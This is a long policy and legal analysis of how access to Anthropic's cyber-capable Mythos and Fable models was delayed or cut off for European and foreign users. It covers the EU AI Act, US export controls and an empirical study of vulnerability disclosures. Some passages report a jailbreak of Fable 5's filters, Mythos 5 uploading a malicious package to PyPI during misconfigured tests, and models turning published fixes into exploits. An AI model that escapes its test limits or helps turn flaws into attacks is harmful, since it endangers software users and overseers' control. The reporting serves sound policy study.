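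The timing also fits this explanation poorly. The Commission had no power to fine in the spring, and it had promised leniency to the Code's signatories until August. Its *General FAQ* states that the AI Office, which supervises these models, would treat signatories who had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. If fear of fines had been decisive, Anthropic should have been most willing to give ENISA access in the spring and most reluctant in September. The prospect of fines from August could still have deterred a release in April, but the company could have withdrawn ENISA's access to a preview with one message.

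The Act's duties explain little of the delay after 1 July. Techzine describes Fable 5 as the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions, so Anthropic had already taken on those duties once Europeans could use Fable 5. Mythos 5's looser filters might have required a further risk assessment, since the Code's process applies to every major deployment decision, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But Anthropic had assessed the model before selling it, so a further assessment would have taken only a few weeks.

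### Does the research exemption cover Glasswing?

One of the Act's two research exemptions, Article 2(6), covers only models that a developer builds and puts into use purely for scientific research. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that companies used to secure their products, so it clearly falls outside this exemption.

Article 2(8) is more promising for Anthropic. It exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. CMS thinks Anthropic could probably rely on this exemption because Glasswing probably does not count as real-world testing. The Act's definitions partly support that reading, since real-world testing means trying out an AI system to collect data and check that it meets the Act's requirements, and Glasswing's partners were not doing that.

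The exemption fits the partners poorly, however, because they were using Mythos to test their own software rather than testing the model, and they would become paying customers once their free credits ran out. It is hard to describe a bank's search for flaws in its payment system as research "regarding" the AI model. An evaluation like the one the British government carried out in April fits the wording much better, as would a test by ENISA to learn what the model can do. If that is right, the exemption gave Anthropic more legal cover for admitting ENISA than for admitting a European bank.

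The developer of an exempt model may still have some duties. Regnier told reporters in April that the Code obliged Anthropic to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". Farrell (2026) argues in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the Act already applies during training if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU, but Anthropic could reply that it had no such plan for Mythos Preview.

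Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, seemed to take a milder view. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Sioli hoped, at the hearing in May, that Anthropic would have honoured its commitments under the Code if and when it released Mythos to the public. A cautious company could conclude that it would face few questions as long as the preview stayed closed.

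### Internal use and output that crosses the border

If the Act already covered Mythos while Europeans had no access to it, Anthropic gained little by keeping them out. Lawyers have proposed two ways the Act might have applied.

One depends on how Anthropic itself used the model. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product sold to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Anthropic might meet this test if it used Mythos to write or secure the code behind its European services. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the question open. The Act never explicitly mentions internal use, and the relevant article uses "putting into service" only for AI systems, meaning finished applications, and not for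 the models inside them. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) finds the second objection unpersuasive, because developers nearly always build a model into some system before their staff use it.

The other depends on what the model produces, because Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". When an American company uses Mythos to patch its browser, millions of Europeans install the patch. Glasswing's partners could also share their findings with outsiders, including regulators, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. If a patch counts as output, the Act covered Mythos from the first week.

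CMS considers it unclear whether the AI Act would cover a model that Europeans cannot use, even if the model were used to attack European systems. The law firm Slaughter and May calls the output rule a potentially open-ended risk for foreign providers. But that rule applies to AI systems, while the duties that would concern Anthropic apply to providers of general-purpose models placed on the market. A court might therefore apply the output rule and still find that Anthropic had none of those duties.

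The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, so these questions remain open. Anthropic's lawyers faced real uncertainty about compliance, but it gave them little reason to exclude Europeans. Under the broad readings, the company had the same duties whether or not it gave ENISA access. It could expect to avoid the Act by excluding Europeans only if it was confident in the narrow reading, under which the Act doesn't apply until a European gets an account.

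### Three causes in Ilves's account

Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry and the Finnish security company WithSecure, made the best-known case against Europe's rules in an article for CEPA. Ilves called the exclusion a rational choice and gave three reasons. First, the Act would have subjected Anthropic to technical documentation and adversarial testing requirements, and to possible fines, as soon as it placed Mythos on the market. Second, the EU had no body able to test a dangerous model in conditions that companies and security agencies would accept. Third, Washington no longer fully trusted its European allies.

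These causes can make one another harder to scrutinize. A company can cite European rules as its reason for restricting access, while the US government cites national security. Ilves called this a "circular shield" with Europe outside it. Ilves did not treat the AI Act as the sole obstacle, although others have used the article that way. The article's proposed remedies put more weight on testing capacity because, Ilves wrote, postponing a fine does not build a secure laboratory.

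The evidence that the EU lacked capacity is fairly good. According to Farrell, technology specialists in the AI Office work on contracts renewed each year for at most six years, and the post of lead scientific adviser, advertised in late 2024, was still empty in April 2026. The Office began enforcing the Act with 36 people. The Commission and ENISA are building a secure platform for testing advanced models, but they don't expect to finish it until the end of 2026. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer interviewed, called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and thought Anthropic might have wanted only the best outside testers, with as few leaks and as little bureaucracy as possible.

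Yet ENISA received Mythos 5 before the platform was ready, so the platform cannot have been a strict condition. ENISA had also received a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, before Mythos, so it could evidently take whatever precautions that model required.

### Comparing ENISA with other users

The table sets ENISA beside other organisations that wanted Mythos.

| Organisation | Subject to the AI Act | Access to Mythos |
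|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Tested it in April |
| US National Security Agency | No | Using it by late May |
| Other US federal agencies | No | Some still seeking it in late May |
| Organisations in Switzerland, Japan and New Zealand | No | Joined in the June extension |
| Organisations in seven EU countries | Yes | Joined in the June extension |
| ENISA | Yes | Offer in June, testing by September |

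The June extension admitted organisations inside and outside the EU at the same time, and even US government agencies were not guaranteed access. On 17 April the White House was still seeking wider access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The federal agencies are a poor comparison in one respect, because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models probably slowed their access, and that dispute had no European equivalent.

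The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, published its tests of Mythos Preview within six days of the announcement. CMS reports that the institute found the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 16 for the next best model. The lack of a law like the AI Act does not explain Britain's early access, because Switzerland and Japan have no such law either and their organisations waited until June. Britain differed in having an institute with a record of testing models, secure procedures and a 2024 agreement with the United States to cooperate on evaluations. This supports Ilves's point about capacity and perhaps the one about trust, since the two are hard to separate for a country that has both.

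By September Britain no longer had an advantage in access to the newest version. An insider told reporters that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 either (Techzine). EU law cannot be the reason a British body lacked it, so the cause is more likely US policy or Anthropic's decision to release each version in stages.

OpenAI's behaviour is the most direct test of whether European law explains the delay, because the same Act applied to OpenAI. In May, five weeks after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI executive George Osborne, a former British chancellor, wrote to the Commission to offer the company's latest cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The plan also covered European businesses and governments, and included briefings by OpenAI's engineers. Regnier publicly contrasted the company's "proactive" approach with the slower talks with Anthropic. By September ENISA had GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra,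 according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). It had received Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September.

So the AI Act did not prevent a developer from giving European authorities a model that can attack software. But the comparison is weaker for the first stage. The cyber version was a variant of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI already sold to the public, so most of the Act's duties would have applied anyway. Mythos Preview had no public version, so giving it to a first European user could have triggered those duties. Anthropic therefore faced a greater legal burden in April than OpenAI did in May.

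That difference disappeared once Fable 5 was on sale. From July, Anthropic was in much the same legal position as OpenAI, yet ENISA waited another 71 days, so something other than the Act must explain most of that wait. The one-week wait for Astra exaggerates the contrast, since Astra was a released product and Mythos 5 was not. GPT-5.6-Cyber would be a fairer comparison, but neither the Commission nor OpenAI has published how long ENISA waited for it.

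OpenAI also had a reason to make an early offer. European politicians were criticising its main rival, and the offer easily won it goodwill. LaCasse saw competitors positioning themselves as alternatives to Anthropic. A company doing that might accept legal risks it would otherwise avoid, so OpenAI's choice does not prove that the risks were small.

### Anthropic's own explanation

Anthropic consistently said it restricted the model because of the danger of misuse. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) summarises its concern as exploitation by hackers, and the company repeated this reason when Europeans pressed for access. The explanation is credible but incomplete. It accounts for the absence of a public release, the security checks on new members and some of the argument over how ENISA would connect to the model.

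Later events also made the concern look reasonable. On 9 September, the day before the Commission's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software (The Next Web). If Anthropic could misconfigure its own tests, it had reason to be careful about where a newcomer would run the model.

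But the risk of misuse explains the programme's size better than it explains which countries had access. ENISA exists to protect the EU's networks, so it is unlikely to carry out attacks. The danger would be a leak, and Anthropic could reasonably have judged that risk higher at an agency it had never worked with than at Microsoft or the British institute. Anthropic has not said this, and it is only a guess that the company applied one standard to everyone and ENISA took longer to meet it.

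### What the public record can establish

The record puts rough limits on how much of the wait each cause explains. The US order held up ENISA for at least 19 days, or 90 if ENISA also needed American approval after the order ended. Adding the 33 days between the first reports of White House opposition and the June offer to the 90 gives 123 days, about four fifths of the wait. The AI Act may have contributed to the first 55 days, though organisations in countries without such a law waited just as long. The other causes leave little for the Act to explain after the offer.

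These limits assume that only one cause was working at a time, which may be wrong. In May, Anthropic may have faced White House objections, a European law its lawyers disliked and an agency it did not know, any of which could have been enough to delay the offer. If so, removing one would have changed nothing. A firm in that position can truthfully tell the Commission that Washington is the problem and tell Washington that European rules are, but neither statement shows what it would have done if it had faced only one of these obstacles.

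Anthropic did not publicly blame the AI Act, which is also only weak evidence against the legal explanation. Companies that dislike a law usually say so, but Anthropic was negotiating with the institution that enforces this one and had reason not to criticize it publicly.

A few documents would explain the wait better than further statements would. If Washington had to clear ENISA, the date it did so would show how much of the last stage of the wait was due to the US. Successive drafts of the access agreement would show whether the two sides were arguing about security, about how much Anthropic could see of EU systems, or about what the AI Office could do with ENISA's results. Advice from Anthropic's lawyers on whether a free test counts as placing a model on the market would show whether the AI Act had any influence in April.

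## How US export controls cut off foreign users

The US order that interrupted ENISA's talks in June 2026 relied on laws written for goods, software and know-how that leave the country. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed in the country on servers Anthropic controlled, and foreign users received only the models' answers. To cut off those users, the US government had to treat access to a running model as an export, which it had never done before.

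### How access can count as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian products that have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. A company that exports a controlled item without the required licence can face criminal charges.

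Under US export controls, a "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. It happens, for example, when an American engineer gives controlled source code to a foreign colleague in Texas. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad.

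BIS can also tell a single company, in a private "is informed" letter, that certain exports now need a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

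*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that whether these powers reach a hosted model depends on what the government is controlling. The model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are the clearest candidate for control, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. Some answers might also be subject to control, since code for a cyberattack is arguably information needed to use a controlled product. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on every answer makes sense only if the developer's filters don't work.

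Controlling all use of the model has the weakest legal basis. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

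The government could reply that distillation lets foreigners extract a model's technology through its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can, with much work, recover its source code.

### The letter to Anthropic

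Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had to apply for an individual licence before making the models available at "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Gizmodo reported that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and another to keep products from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. He did not explain why keeping the models from those services required a ban on Canadians and Japanese.

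The dispute began when Amazon reportedly showed the government a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's filters. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

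Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). A customer's payment details and internet address may suggest a location but don't establish citizenship, and one corporate account can serve employees of many nationalities. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order would have allowed to continue using them.

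### The release decision under a direct order

Anthropic was withholding its models to comply with the law, much as a developer might delay a European launch because of the GDPR, but the law was its own country's. Under the earlier formula, R − K − pL, a release with a benefit of 100, compliance costs of 10 and a loss of 300 was worth 60 when the chance of a violation was one in ten. If a violation is certain, the same release is worth −210, so the developer is better off withholding the model.

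Anthropic might have doubted that the order was lawful, given the arguments against treating access as an export. But even if it had thought a court had only a 50% chance of upholding the order, staying online would have had an expected value of −60 in the same example. Defying the order would have been worthwhile only if that chance was below 30%, and criminal penalties probably made the real threshold much lower. A government can therefore stop a release with a legally weak order if the penalty is large enough.

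The company's customers risked less by suing. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may not rule on that argument.

Anthropic's inability to tell foreign users from American ones raised the cost further. Suppose foreigners accounted for 40 of the 100 in the example. A firm that could check nationality could have kept the American business, worth 50 after compliance costs, but a firm that couldn't would have earned nothing. With more notice, Anthropic might have built such a check, or at least kept serving organisations it had already vetted.

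This kind of withholding differs from withholding caused by compliance uncertainty because Anthropic knew what the government wanted. It should therefore end when the order does, as it did for Fable 5. Commerce dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened the model worldwide the next day. The quick return is strong evidence that the order was the only thing keeping the public model offline.

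### Who regained access first

For the first two weeks, the order created little difference between American and foreign users, because nobody outside the company had either model. The letter quoted in Harvard Law Review named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which may explain why Cisco and Dragos kept the older preview version.

The gap widened when the government relaxed the order. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the list as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer could therefore use the model again at a listed American power company, but not at a French one. Because the exemption applied to organisations, Anthropic could restore access without building the system for checking nationality that it had lacked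 two weeks earlier.

Fable 5 remained under the order for everyone. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, but he did not describe what had changed. He also reserved the right to alter the list at any time, so a listed organisation could lose access again without having done anything wrong.

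Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the 30 June letter covered both models, but foreign defenders did not regain access to Mythos 5 immediately, as ENISA's wait showed.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. It concludes that a state that produces frontier AI can withdraw access within days, regardless of its alliances. CEPA argued that the order, meant to stop attackers, hurt defenders.

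Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, rejects the idea that Washington deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe. In *The Anthropic episode*, he allows that the order may have been either a legitimate response to a security concern or a disproportionate one. The facts mostly support him on intent, since Lutnick singled out no allied country and American customers lost the models too. But whatever the motive, an ally planning its defences has to consider how easily it could lose access, and the government put American organisations first when it began restoring access.

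The order may instead have been aimed at Anthropic. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with the company since February, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber skills. But within two weeks, Anthropic's main rival was also facing restrictions.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security. It called for a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could work together on software flaws, and a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

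OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the first users as a small set of US companies, so most Americans had to wait along with foreigners. Axios reported that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

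OpenAI had received no export order, but one had just taken a competitor's models offline. If a model's head start lasts 6 to 12 months, a 12-day delay uses up 3% to 7% of it. In the earlier example, that is a loss of at most about 6, so even a 2% chance of losing 300 would make it worth agreeing to the government's request. So OpenAI could have complied even if it thought a similar order very unlikely. It might also have agreed because it shared the government's concerns about the model.

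Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October 2026, that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument at greater length. The government now decides what standard a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but Conner thinks the steps together do, because every developer knows what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in June.

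The administration maintains that participation is voluntary. Sacks presented the letter to Anthropic as a last resort against a company that had refused to fix a dangerous product, which would make it an enforcement action separate from the framework. The law also supports the claim that participation is voluntary. As Just Security explains, the president could not lawfully create a mandatory scheme without a statute, and the executive order cited none.

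The two sides disagree partly because a scheme can be legally voluntary even if every firm is afraid to refuse. A developer that declined to take part, released a powerful model and suffered no consequences would show that firms can refuse in practice, but there is no known case of this. Two cases suggest that refusing has consequences. Anthropic refused a request and received an order, while OpenAI accepted one and got clearance in 12 days. But Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon makes its case a poor guide to how the government would treat other firms.

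Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Its objection was to the way Commerce acted, so Conner and Anthropic want much the same from Congress.

### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not publish the text, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). After a White House meeting with technology companies, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that cheaper open models would be exempt.

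The non-profit Protect Democracy Project requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and went to court. On 30 October the government told the group that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the official index, which lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July and 28 messages sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September. The messages identify the trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release.

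That is about one message every three days for twelve weeks, so the government's role in choosing early users had become routine. The index doesn't show how much that role changed the outcome. Officials drew the names from customer lists the developers had submitted, and the officials may have approved every name. It is also unclear whether any partners were foreign.

The government justified the secrecy by saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is plausible for a list of early users, which might help an attacker choose targets. The argument is weaker for the rules themselves, because a developer that doesn't know them can't tell whether its next model will pass. Foreign defenders are even worse off. Conner considers it an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, a body such as Britain's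 AI Security Institute could lose early access without any public decision to exclude it.

The White House may also be taking more control of the process. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that officials had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre to report informally to a White House office. By early December nobody had published the framework.

### China as the second supplier

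A country cut off from American models could turn to Chinese ones, though they are less capable. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of earlier open models but well behind Mythos Preview's 57.2%. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, so there are few alternatives elsewhere.

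On 16 October China proposed its own export controls, covering 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reported that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but that the draft did not cover foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or an API. The US order covered that kind of remote use. Under the Chinese draft, a Spanish hospital could keep sending questions to a model in China, but a developer might need a licence to install a restricted model on the hospital's own servers. Defenders might therefore have to choose between sending sensitive code to China and doing without the model.

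Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers is exempt, so defenders could keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure, giving the Chinese government a say over future releases. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

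## What access does for the security of those who have it and those who do not

Governments argue over access to these models because they assume it makes defenders safer. Until late 2026, the evidence for this came mostly from laboratory tests and developers' own counts of the flaws their models had found. Mosk's November 2026 study of Project Glasswing is better evidence because it tracks what firms published before and after they got Mythos Preview and compares them with firms that could not get it.

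### A race to find the same flaws

Every large program contains flaws that nobody has noticed, and defenders and attackers are searching for the same ones. If a defender finds a flaw first, the vendor can repair it before anyone exploits it, but if an attacker does, the vendor often learns of it only from an attack. Research that Mosk cites found that the repair then took a median of 9 days and an average of 34.

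The value of a search tool therefore depends on how often it finds a flaw before an attacker would have, not on how many flaws it finds in total. In July 2025 Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, found a critical flaw in the database software SQLite that until then only attackers had known about. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it found the flaw early enough for it to be repaired before anyone exploited it.

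If a developer released such a tool to everyone on the same day, attackers would have an advantage in one respect, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find many, repair them and get users to install the repairs. Some policy researchers therefore support staged release, which they call differential access, in which stronger models go to fewer users. A developer might promote a weak model to every defender, offer a stronger one only to vetted users, and give the strongest to a handful of organisations. Even the strictest version includes some defenders, because attackers may steal a withheld model or build their own, and defenders who had never used one would then be unprepared.

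A developer that can give only a few defenders access to a model has to rank them, usually by how safely they can handle it and how many other people depend on them. A small country's water company therefore ranks near the bottom.

### What Mosk compared

The CVE list, an international register, records most published security flaws. Each entry gives a date, the affected vendor and often the person who found the flaw. Mosk collected all 176,384 entries from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database.

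The firms with access are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, because Anthropic's terms barred them throughout. A second comparison group is 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, SAP and Intel, that had no access at the launch. Mosk uses this second group only until May, since some of the 26 may have joined in the June extension.

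For most estimates, Mosk subtracted the growth in the comparison firms' numbers after the launch from the growth in the treated firms' numbers over the same months. This removes lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft publishing far more than Xiaomi, and anything that affected every firm in a given month. The remainder is the effect of access, provided that both groups' numbers would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

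| Outcome for the 13 firms | Before access | Estimated change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per firm per month | 29 | +120% (about 36 more) | Chinese firms |
| High-impact flaws disclosed per firm per month | 14 | +150% (about 23 more) | Chinese firms |
| Flaws disclosed per firm per month, until May | 29 | +40% | Large non-Chinese firms |
| Share of flaws exploited within one month | 1.4% | −0.9 points | Chinese firms |
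| Share of flaws exploited within three months | 1.9% | −1.2 points | Large non-Chinese firms |
| Share already exploited when published | 1.2% | −0.8 points | Chinese firms |

The number of high-impact flaws, which allow above-average damage, rose most. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as flaws that show up as program crashes.

The firms also do not seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change. The firms' own security teams found about 32 flaws per firm per month after the launch, up from 4 before.

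Finding more flaws did not visibly slow repairs. Using flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, Mosk ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

### Which estimate suits an allied country

The 120% figure compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that could use no Anthropic model. A French software company in April 2026 was better off than the second group because it could still buy Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. When Mosk separately accounted for the first group's access to Opus 4.6, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. That estimate may be too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and the calculation attributes that month's effect to Opus.

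The comparison with large non-Chinese firms, whose situation is close to that of an excluded ally, gives 40%. This estimate is less precise and covers only the first two months. The treated firms' lead over Chinese firms was also modest in those months, at about 27% and then 68%, and grew later. If the effect would have grown in the same way for an allied firm, a firm that waited eight weeks missed the early, smaller part of the benefit.

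### What attackers did with the extra flaws

The rise in disclosures explains most of the fall in the share of flaws exploited, so the fall is less of a success for defenders than it appears. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 1.4% of them, or five or six, within a month. If disclosures rise by 120% to about 830 and attackers still exploit five or six, the share falls to about 0.65%. That is a drop of nearly 0.8 percentage points, compared with the estimated drop of 0.9.

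Mosk's counts suggest the same. Both before and after the launch, the treated firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using when they became public, stayed at about four a month. With so few cases, the data rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms but not a moderate change in either direction. Mosk calls the lower share suggestive and does not claim that access reduced attacks. Attackers probably prepared most of the mid-2026 zero-days before the launch, so any reduction would show up later.

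The result still eases the fear that a surge in disclosures would give attackers more flaws to exploit. The extra flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard score that predicts exploitation, and researchers published demonstration attacks for them at the usual rate. But attackers mostly ignored them, perhaps because they could use only a few flaws at a time. AI tools that save attackers labour could remove that limit.

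### Where the outside researchers went

Independent researchers find many flaws, and vendors pay them for valid reports. None of these researchers had Mythos Preview, and those who searched the code of firms that had access now competed with it. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Researchers were no more likely to stop working.

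Mosk interprets this as a benefit that spread to firms without access. The benefit is small in absolute terms, because most researchers find few flaws. Researchers who had worked mostly on the treated firms' code found roughly one fewer flaw there every two years. In other code, they went from finding about one flaw every four years to one every 20 months. Part of the decline at the treated firms may continue a trend that started in 2025.

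Newcomers more than replaced them. Outside reports to the treated firms roughly tripled, and most came from people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Some newcomers may have been using public AI models, though Mosk did not test this.

### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic chose the 13 firms, which are among the world's largest software companies. They could probably make better use of the model than a regional hospital or a firm with two programmers, so the estimates do not predict what a new member would gain. The main estimate remains statistically significant under several methods designed for small groups, and dropping any one firm changes it little. But the firms are too few and too similar to show how the effect varies with size or skill.

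Chinese disclosure rules differ too. Since September 2021, vendors in China have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a fix exists or share them with foreign organisations other than the vendor. Rules that stay the same do not bias the comparison, but a clampdown in April 2026 would have made the treated firms' growth look larger than it was. Mosk found no sign of a clampdown, although nobody outside China can count flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database. Disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193, and more independent researchers were credited.

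The study also counts published flaws, but publishing a flaw makes a computer safer only if someone installs the fix. Mosk could see when vendors and Linux distributors released fixes, but not when users installed them.

### Who bears the cost of exclusion

Repairs to widely used software spread quickly between countries. Linux distributors' security teams had no access to the model, yet they typically passed on repairs for the treated firms' flaws within a day. Countries with no Glasswing members therefore gained some of the benefit without paying for it.

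Countries without access did not get their own software checked. Glasswing covered only members' own systems and open-source code, so no member had a reason or permission to examine another country's tax system, hospital booking software or railway controls. The June extension brought in some operators of such systems but still left out most of the world's roughly 195 countries.

Commercial software outside the programme also received less scrutiny. The table, based on Mosk's data, gives the average number of flaws published each month in the products of six companies.

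| Company | Access at the launch | January 2024 to March 2026 | April to May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Oracle | No | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| SAP | No | 15 | 17 | 21 |
| Tenda | Barred | 42 | 49 | 30 |
| Huawei | Barred | 19 | 16 | 12 |

These counts are harder to interpret than the estimates because a low count may mean that a product has few flaws. Oracle's jump is also ambiguous, since the company may have joined in June or found its flaws with other tools. Still, a shortage of flaws left to find is unlikely to explain why the count for SAP's business software, which many large European companies use, barely moved while Oracle's rose 25-fold.

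Excluding a company also harms its customers, including those in countries that have access. Chinese routers and cameras are sold far beyond China. Attackers take over large numbers of these devices and use them together, so a flaw that a barred manufacturer fails to find can lead to an attack on an American bank.

The harm to excluded firms would also take longer to appear than Mosk's six months. Attackers eventually exploited about 1.6% of the flaws in Chinese products, similar to the rate for other firms outside Glasswing. But the first evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after a flaw's publication, compared with the day of publication for the treated firms. If Chinese companies have become easier targets since April 2026, little of the evidence would have been public by October.

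### When a published repair helps an attacker

Vendors usually reveal something about a flaw when they repair it, because anyone can compare the new code with the old. Research that Mosk cites found that attacks on a flaw can multiply by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. By then, only people who delayed the update are still vulnerable.

Publishing a software flaw and its repair makes a user safer only if attackers are less likely to strike before the user installs the repair than they were to find and exploit the flaw on their own. Suppose attackers had a 5% chance of finding a flaw unaided and using it against a certain hospital. If the hospital installs the repair within two days, publication might reduce the risk to 0.5%. If it takes six months, publication might raise the risk to 10%, because the repair shows attackers where to look.

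AI models are making slow updating more dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment with the Firefox browser in which a freely downloadable model could reliably produce a working attack from fixes that the developer had published but not yet delivered to users. In that case, even users who installed every update immediately would have been exposed for a time. Software makers could reduce this risk by shortening the interval between publishing a fix and delivering it.

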